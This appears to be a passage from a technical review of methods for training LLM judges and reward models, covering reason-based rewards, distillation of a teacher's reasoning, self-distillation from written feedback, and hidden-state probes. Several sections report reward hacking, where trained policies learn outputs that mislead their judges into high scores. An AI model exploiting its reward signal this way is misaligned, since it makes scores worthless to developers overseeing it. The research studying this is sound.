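The newer results also show that a verdict-only reward works least well on chat. The 4-billion-parameter judge trained with Dr. GRPO scored 94.0% on the mathematics pairs in RM-Bench but 68.9% on the chat pairs. Hong and colleagues argue that in mathematics the criterion is already known to be correctness, and the judge only has to apply it carefully. In chat, the judge must also determine whether accuracy, tone or brevity matters most for the question. The reward depends only on whether the final verdict was right, so it doesn't directly distinguish choosing the wrong criterion from applying the right one badly.

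## Adding a teacher's reasoning or written feedback to reinforcement learning

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. They tested models on problems from the MATH dataset and on response pairs from HelpSteer3, whose annotators explained their preferences in writing. When the models answered a mathematics problem correctly, their reasoning was almost never invalid. On the response pairs, the model's critique did not match the annotators' explanation in 44% of correct verdicts from one 7-billion-parameter judge, 34% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

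A critique can differ from an annotator's and still be sound, so these figures may overstate the amount of bad reasoning. The researchers checked the comparison on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 92% of them correctly when it compared their main points with the human explanation, but only 73% without that explanation. For the cheaper GPT-5-mini, the figures were 86% and 49%. A language model can therefore check whether a critique agrees with a human explanation, but it is a poor substitute for that explanation.

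Training a judge on verdicts alone makes its reasons less like the annotators' reasons. In the experiment by Wang, Liu and colleagues, the share of the annotators' reasons that the judge also gave fell from 25% to 21% after this training. The share of the judge's reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

Wang, Liu and colleagues then added the annotators' reasons to the reward. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance before its verdict, and a language model matches them one to one with the annotator's reasons. The reward is

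R = v · (1/n) Σ P(k) · m(k)

where v is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of reasons the annotator gave. For the judge's k-th reason, m(k) is 1 if it matches one of the annotator's and 0 if it does not, and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match.

Suppose an annotator prefers B in the coat question because A adds the two discounts together and because A's price is wrong. A judge that chooses B and gives three reasons, of which the first and third match the annotator's, gets a reward of (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. If the second and third match instead, the reward is (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58, because its first reason doesn't match. If the judge chooses A, the reward is 0. The researchers also tried rewarding the reasons without the verdict, but the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

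| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The share of annotators' reasons that the judge also gave rose to 37%. On creative writing, which was outside the training material and had reasons written by different people, the share was 24% before training, 17% after training on verdicts and 25% after training with the combined reward. The combined reward therefore prevented a decline there but barely improved on the original model.

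Most preference datasets contain no explanations. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried giving the judge a bonus for matching the human critique where one existed and rewarding only its verdict elsewhere. This did worse than ignoring the critiques, which the researchers attribute to a conflict between the two reward schemes. They had more success training a second model on the explained pairs to predict the bonus for the rest. This model has to keep learning alongside the judge because the judge's critiques change during training. A version trained only at the start became less accurate as training went on.

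The 7-billion-parameter judge trained with the bonus on 164,000 pairs scored higher on all seven benchmarks than one trained the same way without it. The paper reports that the average rose from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists for the better judge average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points, not 3.2. Each training step took 196 seconds with the bonus and 156 without it.

### Starting from the teacher's reasoning traces

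A larger model can supply reasoning for every example, so people don't have to write any. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this helps. The teacher was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose reasoning is visible. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. The study used these scores as reference labels throughout, so it measures how well a judge agrees with this teacher rather than with people.

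The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters in two ways. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach judges without reasoning to give the teacher's score directly. They first taught judges with reasoning to reproduce the teacher's reasoning traces and scores, then trained them with GRPO. They used this second method, which takes more compute, only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

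The reward in the GRPO stage depends on how far the judge's score ŝ is from the teacher's score s:

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

The largest possible error on this scale is 9 points, and its square is 81, so the reward for a valid score runs from 0 to 1. An invalid score earns −1. If the teacher scored a response 7, a judge that predicts 5 earns 1 − 4/81 = 0.95, and one that predicts 0 earns 1 − 49/81 = 0.40.

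GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group, so these rewards may be less generous than they look. Suppose the correct score is 7 and four traces for the same response end in scores of 7, 7, 5 and 0. Their advantages are +0.64, +0.64, +0.45 and −1.73, so training still encourages the near miss. If only exact matches were rewarded, the advantages would be +1 for each 7 and −1 for both the 5 and the 0. If the scores are instead 7, 7, 5 and 5, training discourages the near misses even with the original rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation turns a difference of 0.05 into advantages of +1 and −1.

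Reinforcement learning with GRPO mainly fixed the judges' formatting. After learning from the traces, the judges produced malformed output, such as endlessly repeating text, 5% to 10% of the time. GRPO cut this to less than 1%.

To test whether the traces were necessary, Liu and colleagues also trained judges with GRPO alone. The table gives agreement with the teacher on 738 test examples, measured as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100.

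| Judge | GRPO alone | Teacher's traces, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.10 | 85.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.99 | 89.34 |

The traces added 3.35 points for the larger judge but only 0.84 for the smaller one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trace length also mattered. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on traces from each of gpt-oss-120b's three reasoning-effort settings.

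| Teacher's reasoning effort | Average length of the judge's reasoning | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 85.99 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.34 |

Raising reasoning effort from low to medium added 6.1 points and used about 157 more tokens, while raising it from medium to high added 3.4 points and used about 781 more. The comparison slightly favours longer reasoning because the reference scores came from the high setting and the low-effort judge had 125,000 training examples instead of about 165,000. The researchers had dropped cases in which brief reasoning led the teacher to a different score.

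### Using the judges to train other models

Liu and colleagues then used the judges to reward three chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters during training. A model trained in this way is called a policy. They trained the policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, on about 117,000 prompts that the judges had not seen. The reward was the judge's expected score. At intervals, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 other prompts.

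Nearly every policy eventually scored close to 9 with its own judge. The teacher's scores depended heavily on how the judge had been trained.

| Judge | Agreement with the teacher | Teacher's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Eventually fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the teacher's rubrics | 89.72 | Eventually fell |
| 4B, GRPO alone | 85.10 | Eventually fell |
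| 8B, GRPO alone | 85.99 | Eventually fell |
| 8B, low-effort traces | 79.88 | Eventually fell |
| 8B, medium-effort traces | 85.99 | Better than with low-effort traces, but worse on average than with high-effort ones |
| 4B, high-effort traces | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 8B, high-effort traces | 89.34 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the teacher on a fixed test set was a poor predictor of how the teacher would score policies trained with that judge. The judge with the highest agreement in the table, at 89.72, used rubrics that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt but gave its score without reasoning. The teacher eventually scored the policies trained with it badly. The 4-billion-parameter judge trained on high-effort traces agreed with the teacher less often, but the teacher's scores for its policies kept rising.

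Among judges without reasoning, larger ones generally allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but did not prevent it. A KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point did not prevent the decline either, at any of the four strengths tested. The teacher's traces were not always enough to prevent it. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge also got worse, though less severely than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

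The highest scores came from outputs that misled the judges, so those scores did not show that the policies' answers had improved. The judges trained on high-effort traces had come to imitate gpt-oss-120b more closely, including its weaknesses. Rising scores are no more reassuring to a developer than falling ones. If the teacher's score falls, they can at least see that the policy is exploiting its judge, but they can't see this from the scores if the policy misleads the teacher too.

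This result also weakens the evidence that rewarding human reasons leads to better policies. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a policy with each version of their 30-billion-parameter judge and tested it on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by a language model. The policy scored 69.1% with the combined reward and 62.0% with the verdict-only one. Wang, Wang and colleagues found a similar advantage with their 7-billion-parameter judge. Its policy won 52.3% of comparisons against the policy from the verdict-only judge and lost 39.4%, averaged over four large models used as evaluators. The winning policy also wrote shorter answers, so length bias does not explain the result. However, it was trained for only 100 steps, while the sharpest rise in Liu and colleagues' experiment began after roughly 700 to 1,000. Neither comparison used human evaluators.

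A smaller experiment with pairwise judges followed the same pattern. Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B matched the teacher's choice on 94.8% of pairs with reasoning and 90.0% without it. The teacher's scores rose for the policy trained with the reasoning judge and fell for the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge. Pairwise training took about six times as long as pointwise training on the same hardware, because a group of eight responses needs only eight scores but contains 28 pairs. Pointwise training with a reasoning judge still used 32 Nvidia A100 processors for the policy and another 32 for the judge, and took about 120 hours for 1,200 steps.

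### Using written feedback to turn a judge into its own teacher

A developer without a suitable larger model can use a copy of the judge as the teacher, provided the copy has information the student lacks. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this on-policy self-distillation. The extra information can be a solution, a demonstration or feedback on an earlier attempt. Hong and colleagues used an annotator's one- or two-sentence explanation of a preference.

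The student receives the question and the two responses, and writes a critique with a verdict. The teacher receives the same prompt plus the annotator's explanation, and computes next-token probabilities at every position in the student's text. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, as in ordinary on-policy distillation. Because the student never receives the explanation, it has to learn to choose the right criteria without help. The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's, which keeps training stable.

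Suppose the annotator wrote, "A adds the two discounts, so its price is wrong." If the student begins its critique of the coat answers with "The most important criterion is", the teacher will probably favour "correctness" over "detail" as the next word. Training then corrects the student's choice of criterion at that word.

Much of the training signal comes from words that name or define a criterion. Hong and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to mark the passages that did this in 102 critiques, which contained about 104,000 tokens. These passages made up 16.7% of the tokens but accounted for 44.4% of the total divergence between student and teacher. The criterion names alone made up 0.4% of the tokens and 11.1% of the divergence.

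The method is position-selective because it trains on only some of the tokens. It chooses them by comparing the entropy of the two distributions, a measure of how evenly each spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

ΔH = H(student) − H(teacher)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v. A positive ΔH means that the feedback made the model's next-token prediction more certain, and a negative ΔH means that it became less certain. The table shows an invented example of each.

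| Student's probabilities | Teacher's probabilities | ΔH |
|---|---|---|
| "clarity" 0.4, "correctness" 0.3, "detail" 0.3 | "correctness" 0.9, "clarity" 0.05, "detail" 0.05 | +0.69 |
| "detail" 0.9, "correctness" 0.1 | "correctness" 0.4, "accuracy" 0.3, "arithmetic" 0.3 | −0.76 |

In the first row, the teacher puts most of its probability on a single word suggested by the feedback. In the second, the student had put most of its probability on the wrong criterion, and the teacher spreads its own over several ways of naming the right one. Hong and colleagues argue that the first kind of signal trains the judge to memorise a phrase, while the second teaches it the underlying idea. They therefore rank the tokens of each critique by ΔH, discard the 70% with the highest values and train on the rest.

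The table compares this method with Dr. GRPO, which rewards only the verdict. Both use Qwen3-4B and the same human preferences. "Focus" measures whether a judge prefers answers that stay on topic.

| Benchmark | Dr. GRPO | Self-distillation, all tokens | Self-distillation, selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 68.9% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 94.0% | 93.5% | 94.1% |
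| RewardBench 2, factuality | 62.7% | 68.4% | 70.7% |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 75.8% | 80.2% | 77.8% |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 86.3% | 85.8% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench 2, overall | 70.4% | 71.7% | 73.4% |

Written feedback helped most on chat, factuality and focus. In mathematics, it made little difference or did slightly worse.

Averaged over the two benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 76.1% with Dr. GRPO, 77.7% with self-distillation on all tokens and 79.0% with selection. A 30-billion-parameter judge scored 80.3%, 80.2% and 82.5%, so written feedback without selection brought no overall gain at that size. The researchers compared four selection thresholds on the same two benchmarks, which may make the best result look slightly better than it is.

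The gain from selection is better established than the explanation for it. If tokens with a high ΔH mainly teach memorised phrases, training on them instead of the recommended ones should make a judge worse. The larger judge did score lower, at 79.2%, but the smaller one scored 78.4%, which is better than training on all tokens and only 0.7 points below the recommended selection.

Writing the explanations adds little work, because annotators have to find a reason for their preference anyway. Longer feedback did not help. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a detailed rubric for every pair, on average nearly eight times as long as the human explanation, and the 4-billion-parameter judge trained with these rubrics averaged 77.7%, compared with 79.0% with the human explanations. Hong and colleagues suggest that the rubrics included criteria that had not affected the preference. The method also depends on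 the quality of the explanations, since the teacher could learn almost nothing from "B is better overall" about which criterion to apply.

Their training data came from HelpSteer3. After removing ties, multilingual pairs and duplicates within each split, they found that about 918 of the 1,553 validation pairs were exact copies of training pairs, and removed those too. Any study that trains on the original dataset and tests on its validation set may be partly measuring memorization.

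Hong and colleagues used their judges to select responses, not to train a policy. For each creative-writing prompt in Arena-Hard, the 30-billion-parameter versions chose the best of eight responses through a series of pairwise comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the chosen responses with the benchmark's reference answers. Responses chosen by the Dr. GRPO judge won 55.6% of the time, and those chosen by the judge trained on selected tokens won 63.2%. The model that wrote the responses had never been trained against either judge, so the experiment could not reveal the kind of exploitation that Liu and colleagues found.

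### Keeping the conclusion and dropping the reasoning

A judge that writes hundreds of tokens before each score is slow, particularly when it has to score every output of a model in training. In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a large judge to reason and then taught a smaller one to predict its scores without writing reasoning. Z-Reward judges images produced from written prompts, so its results may not carry over to judges of text.

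Human annotators scored images from 1 to 5, in half points, on realism, aesthetics, physical plausibility and fit to the prompt. A 27-billion-parameter teacher then trained on these scores with GRPO. Two additional losses pushed its scores towards the annotated score for each image and the annotated score difference between images made from the same prompt. The teacher writes out its reasoning and then assigns a probability to each possible score. Using the expected score, which is the average weighted by these probabilities, as the reward gave more accurate judges than using the written score.

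The 9-billion-parameter student is trained to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher's score distribution, so it learns the scores that the teacher's reasoning produces but not the reasoning text. The table shows the share of same-prompt image pairs that each small judge ranked in the same order as the human annotators.

| 9-billion-parameter judge | Accuracy | Output tokens per score |
|---|---|---|
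| Supervised fine-tuning on human scores | 74.6% | 1 |
| GRPO with the two additional losses | 84.0% | About 750 |
| On-policy distillation of the teacher's reasoning | 83.1% | About 750 |
| Distillation of the teacher's scores | 88.6% | 1 |

The student scored within a point of its teacher's 89.6% and beat the small judges that wrote out their reasoning. Jin and colleagues suggest that a 9-billion-parameter model's own reasoning is too poor for the teacher's corrections to help much. They did not train a student on only the teacher's most likely score, so it is unclear how much the full distribution helped. The teacher still needs human labels for training, but the student needs only images, prompts and the teacher's distributions.

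Jin and colleagues also used the student to train an image generator. For 400 prompts, professional annotators compared images from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The share of comparisons that favoured the trained generator was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share that favoured the original. A judge that writes no reasoning can therefore improve the model it trains, even though Liu and colleagues' judges without reasoning eventually failed to do so. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify why their results differed. Liu and colleagues trained text models through sampled rewards, while Jin and colleagues adjusted an image generator directly along the gradient of the judge's score. Only Jin and colleagues' judge had learned from a teacher's full score distribution.

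## Training a probe on a frozen model

The small judge in Z-Reward gave its scores without writing any reasoning, but it still required training a 9-billion-parameter model. A probe needs far less training. Qwen3-1.7B represents each token as 2,048 numbers, so a linear probe on one of its layers has 2,049 parameters to train.

### From a hidden state to a rubric score

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train probes to check one rubric criterion at a time. Their procedure has six steps:

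1. Write a prompt that contains the question, one response and one criterion, and ends by asking whether the response meets the criterion.
2. Run the frozen model on the prompt once, without generating any text, and save the last token's hidden state at every layer.
3. Rescale each number in the hidden states by its mean and standard deviation over the training examples.
4. Fit a logistic classifier to the labels at each layer.
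5. Use separate development questions to choose the best layer and the threshold above which a criterion counts as met.
6. Test the chosen probe on a third set of questions.

The classifier computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w a list of weights of the same length, b a constant and σ the logistic function. The product w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. Training minimises the cross-entropy

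L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the label is "met" and 0 if it is "failed". Only w and b change. The developer computes the hidden states once and can then try other layers, thresholds and classifiers at almost no cost.

A full rubric needs one pass through the model per criterion. The response's score is the weighted average of the probabilities:

R = Σ aⱼpⱼ / Σ aⱼ

where aⱼ is the weight of criterion j. Suppose a rubric for the coat question gives a weight of 5 to the correct price, 3 to showing the price after each discount and 2 to brevity. If the probe's probabilities for a response are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the score is (4.5 + 1.2 + 1.4)/10 = 0.71. Rounding each probability to a yes or no first would give 0.70. If the probability for the correct price were only 0.6, the weighted score would drop to 0.56, while the rounded score would stay at 0.70. The probabilities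 therefore separate responses that yes-or-no verdicts would treat as equal, which is useful for ranking and for rewards.

### INSPECTOR: learning from a few hundred ratings

Li and colleagues call their method INSPECTOR. They had Llama-3-8B answer questions from GSM8K, MATH and the graduate-level science set GPQA. DeepSeek-V3 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities: consistency with the problem, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy.

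The ratings were uneven. For fluency on GSM8K, 7,317 of the 7,513 answers got a 5 and only 17 got a 1. A probe could have been accurate just by always predicting 5, so the researchers randomly discarded answers until every score had as many as the rarest one. This left between 17 and 142 answers per score, and fewer than 100 in 13 of the 15 combinations of quality and dataset. They trained the probes on four-fifths of the remaining answers and tested them on the rest.

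They took each layer's hidden state, either averaged over tokens or from the last token, and compressed it to 50 numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the examples differ most. They then ranked the layers by how well a logistic probe did on each. They also tried combining the best layers and using other simple classifiers.

The table shows F1 scores averaged over the 15 combinations. In the two-class version, ratings of 4 and 5 count as high quality and the rest as low.

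| Model | Two classes, prompted | Two classes, probe | Five classes, prompted | Five classes, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7% | 77.5% | 18.0% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.7% | 77.8% | 13.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.9% | 80.8% | 18.3% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2% | 78.3% | 23.3% | 51.0% |

Li and colleagues summarise the probes' results as 80% to 90% for two classes and 50% to 60% for five, but the averages are at or below the bottom of those ranges. The probes can separate good answers from bad ones fairly well, but they are poor at assigning exact grades. Individual results are also imprecise, because the test set for fluency on GSM8K had only 17 answers, so each one was worth about six points.

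Fine-tuning worked poorly with so little data. On the balanced two-class test, a judge that calls every answer low quality gets an F1 score of about 45%. RoBERTa, an encoder from 2019, scored between 43% and 47% on all 15 combinations after fine-tuning, so it had learned almost nothing. Fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B averaged 50.4%, slightly worse than the same model with prompting alone.

The two-class probes were accurate enough to filter training data. Li and colleagues ranked Llama-3-8B's answers by how many of the five qualities the Qwen3-1.7B probes rated as high, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the top-ranked ones. The resulting model did about as well as one trained on answers chosen using DeepSeek-V3's own ratings, and generally better than one trained on random answers.

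### Whether judging needs less capacity than generating

Li and colleagues explain their results with the "semantic capacity asymmetry hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, judging text takes much less capacity than generating it, so a small model's hidden states can contain the information needed to judge a text even when the model cannot write a good judgment.

Their results show that prompting a small model can miss information that its hidden states contain. They don't establish the hypothesis, because the experiments compare two ways of getting a judgment from a model and never compare judging with generating. A direct test would measure whether a model can solve a problem and whether a probe on the same model can judge answers to that problem. The comparison between probing and prompting also favours the probe, which learned from examples how DeepSeek-V3 assigns scores such as 3 or 4,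 while the prompted model was given none.

The probe may also rely on cues that have little to do with quality, such as an answer's length or the type of problem. Li and colleagues tested how well the probes generalise between two sets of mathematics problems by training them on GSM8K and testing them on MATH, and vice versa. The two-class scores for Qwen3-1.7B fell to between 24% and 63%, and six of the ten were no better than the 45% that comes from calling everything low quality. The five-class scores fell to between 10% and 28%. Much of what the probes had learned therefore applied only to the dataset they were trained on.

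### Probes for rubric criteria

Xie and colleagues trained their probe on more data and a narrower question. They built two datasets and used GPT-4o for every label. PointRubric has 1,042 general questions, each with four responses and six criteria. RaR-Science-Static has 1,500 science questions, each with 6 to 11 criteria and two responses, the original dataset's reference answer and one written by Qwen3-4B. The researchers used 1,000 science questions for training, 200 for development and 300 for testing.

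They compared three ways of reading a verdict from the same model. The table gives macro-F1 on the science test questions.

| Model | Generated verdict | Token probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The probe on the smallest model did better than both other ways of reading a judgment from the largest model. Of 4,518 decisions by Qwen3-1.7B, only the probe was right on 33.0%, and only the generated verdict was right on 7.8%. The generated verdicts were mostly too lenient. For example, one criterion required an answer about stars to explain that fusion turns mass into energy. The response mentioned only the fusion of hydrogen into helium. The generated verdict passed it, while the probe correctly failed it.

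Part of the probe's advantage over token probabilities may come from its threshold. The researchers chose the probe's threshold on labelled data, but with token probabilities they passed a criterion whenever "Yes" was more probable than "No". Suppose a lenient model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 when a criterion is met and 0.7 when it is not. A threshold of 0.5 would pass every criterion, while a threshold of 0.8 would judge them all correctly. Adjusting the token-probability threshold on the development questions might have closed some of the gap.

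Simple features of the text may also explain part of the probe's score. A probe on the first of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers already scored 0.738, although the model has done very little processing there. Some criteria are probably met much more often than others, and a probe can learn this from their wording. From layer 16 on, probes scored between 0.828 and 0.841. The gain of about 0.10 over the first layer is better evidence than the full score that the model had compared the response with the criterion.

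The probe needed few training questions. It scored 0.767 with 50, 0.805 with 100 and 0.834 with all 1,000. Each question has two responses and an average of 7.5 criteria, which gives about 15 labels per question, or 1,500 for 100 questions. Choosing the layer and threshold also required labels for the development questions. GPT-4o's labels for all 1,200 training and development questions cost about $11.62.

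A bigger concern is that the probe does worse on responses from models that were not in its training data. When Xie and colleagues added responses from Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B to the test set, the probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741, and its agreement with GPT-4o fell from 84.3% of decisions to 74.6%. Half the responses in the enlarged set were the original ones, which implies agreement of only about 65% on the new ones. A change of subject did less harm. In a separate experiment with 350 training questions, a probe trained on science scored 0.754 on science and 0.718 on medicine.

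All of these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o. A member of the research team judged 600 PointRubric items without seeing GPT-4o's labels and agreed with 90.9% of them after weighting by importance. The disagreements were mostly about qualities such as clarity and completeness.

### Using the last token or an average

The two studies differ on how to turn a prompt's hidden states into a single input for the probe. Li and colleagues recommend averaging over all tokens. Xie and colleagues found that averaging gave a macro-F1 of 0.761, compared with 0.834 when they used only the last token.

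The recommendation to average is based on a test of only one quality, on one dataset, with two models. In the full INSPECTOR results, averaging was best in 11 of the 15 five-class combinations, but the last token was best in 9 of the 15 two-class ones.

The design of the prompts probably explains much of the disagreement. A language model reads from left to right, so a token's hidden state can't reflect anything that comes after it. Xie and colleagues put the criterion after the response, so the response's hidden states contain no information about the criterion, and averaging mixes them with the few hidden states that do. In INSPECTOR, each probe judges only one quality, such as fluency, so it can learn to recognize that quality from the response's hidden states. The last token is the safer choice when the criterion changes between examples, but a developer can easily test both methods on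 development data.

### The probe as a reward judge

Xie and colleagues also used their probes as reward judges. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO on 1,600 science questions, sampling four responses to each. Only the judge differed between runs. They fitted new probes for this experiment on 500 responses, whose 3,766 labels cost about $2.43. GPT-4o then scored each policy's answers to 100 other questions.

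| Reward judge | Judge's macro-F1 in the earlier test | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | not applicable | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| Qwen3-8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| Qwen3-8B, generated verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

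The 1.7-billion-parameter probe produced the best policy, but its interval overlaps widely with that of the 8-billion-parameter generative judge, and each judge was used to train only one policy. The results support the claim that the small probe works about as well as the larger judge, but not that it works better.

All the trained policies clearly improved on the original. In a blind comparison, a human annotator preferred the policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe on 72 of 100 questions and the original on 6. That trained policy also scored 38.8% on GPQA's multiple-choice questions, up from 33.5% before training. GPQA has an answer key, so this gain does not depend on GPT-4o's judgments.

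The 8-billion-parameter probe had the best macro-F1 but produced the worst of the trained policies. Xie and colleagues suggest that its rewards were too uniform. In eight groups of four responses from step 800, the checkpoint used for the comparison, its average reward was 1.000 and the standard deviation within a group was 0.0005, so GRPO had almost no differences to learn from. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe had an average reward of 0.911 and a standard deviation of 0.032.

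Tiny differences in reward can do more harm than none, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies them. The policy may have learned from noise for much of its training.

The policy may also have learned to exploit the probe. The probe gave near-perfect rewards to responses from a policy that GPT-4o scored at 0.506, and GPT-4o gave zero to one of that policy's answers, which was full of repeated formatting text. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe also gave rewards that were too high, though by less. Liu and colleagues observed this failure with judges that do not reason, and some of their policies changed most sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps. The probe comparison ended at step 800, so it provides little evidence about longer training.

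The probe's speed advantage is more certain. By step 800, the 8-billion-parameter generative judge had used 24.98 hours of judging time, 10.7 times the 2.33 hours used by the 1.7-billion-parameter probe. On 385 criteria from one validation run, the probe took 31 seconds and the generative judge 492. Some of this difference comes from the size of the models. The whole training run took 8 hours 52 minutes with the probe and 11 hours 12 minutes with the generative judge. The saving was only 21% because the judge works in parallel and the policy still has to generate responses and learn from them.

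### Probes for pairwise preferences

A pairwise probe can use the difference between two hidden states. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, run each comparison through the model twice. For the coat question, one prompt would end with a statement that the better answer is Choice 1, and the other with a statement that it is Choice 2. The two prompts are otherwise identical, so subtracting their final hidden states removes most of what they share, such as the topic and the length of the responses. The probe then computes

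p = σ(w · [(h₁ − m₁) − (h₂ − m₂)])

where h₁ and h₂ are the two hidden states, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages over the dataset. Subtracting the averages removes the effect of the words "Choice 1" and "Choice 2" themselves.

Maiya and colleagues also tried choosing w without labels, by taking the direction in which the differences vary most. This works if the differences vary mainly by which choice the model represents as better. The method doesn't identify which end of that direction means "better", so a developer still needs at least a few labelled pairs to determine this.

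The researchers tested both versions on models of 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, using six datasets of text quality and common-sense reasoning. The probe trained without labels beat prompting in every case except with the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training with labels improved results further, especially on text quality, where human opinions matter more.

The unlabelled probes also transferred well. With Llama-3.1-70B, they scored at least 0.98 on a story-completion dataset regardless of which other dataset they were trained on, while the labelled probes ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. These transfer results come from a model far larger than a small judge.

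Mukherjee and Sitaram examined when a pairwise probe is worth training. One test used the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse response looks better on the surface. The verdicts of 50 judges, averaged over both orders of the responses, matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Probes on the same judges' hidden states matched the labels 84.6% of the time.

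Much of that gain came from response length. Always choosing the shorter response scores about 80% on this benchmark. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The hidden states do contain information about quality beyond these features, but much less than the 84.6% score implies.

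Across eight benchmarks, the gain from probes was largest where response length alone predicted the human label. On JudgeBench, where length is almost no help, the probes scored 54.8% and the order-averaged verdicts 54.5%. Before training a probe, developers can check how well length predicts the label by fitting a classifier using only response lengths. In these experiments, probes were worth the effort when that classifier was at least about 75% accurate. The trained probes generally did not transfer from one benchmark to another.

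Mukherjee and Sitaram found no advantage for probes in rubric scoring, which appears to contradict the results of Xie and colleagues. But Mukherjee and Sitaram's two rubric tests were much harder, and each had only 80 human scores, in Indian languages. Neither the judges' own scores nor the probes' correlated meaningfully with the human scores, so the tests are weak evidence about rubric scoring in general.

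### Probes compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sometimes beats a probe trained on the same data. On PointRubric, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B with LoRA to output the same verdicts as GPT-4o. This raised its weighted accuracy from 0.518 to 0.902, compared with 0.875 for the probe. The 95% intervals do not overlap, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain the difference.

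This result did not hold elsewhere. The same training lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PointRubric from 0.888 to 0.846, and the fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.708 on the science questions, below the probe's 0.835. The fine-tuned models were trained to judge a whole rubric at once but tested on one criterion at a time, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Training a probe on a fine-tuned model was usually no better than training one on the original.

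Other comparisons of probes with fine-tuning also conflict. With 256 human labels, Mukherjee and Sitaram got an average accuracy of 55.0% from the judges' verdicts, 63.4% from a probe and 72.4% from LoRA. Their probe was especially small, using a single number from each layer. Maiya and colleagues used 5,000 examples and found that probes beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning on three Gemma 2 models. More data should favour fine-tuning, which can change far more weights, so the larger dataset cannot explain the disagreement. The tasks and training settings also differed, and neither study searched for the best fine-tuning settings on each task.

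### Estimating whether a verdict is right

A probe can also work alongside a judge that writes its reasoning. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, let the judge finish its reasoning and verdict, then use the last token's hidden state to predict whether the verdict is correct. The training label is 1 if the verdict matches the reference label and 0 if it does not. The loss is the Brier score, the average of

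(c − y)²

where c is the predicted chance that the verdict is right and y is the label. A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the verdict is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. If verdicts of a certain kind are right 70% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the probe predicts 0.7 for them.

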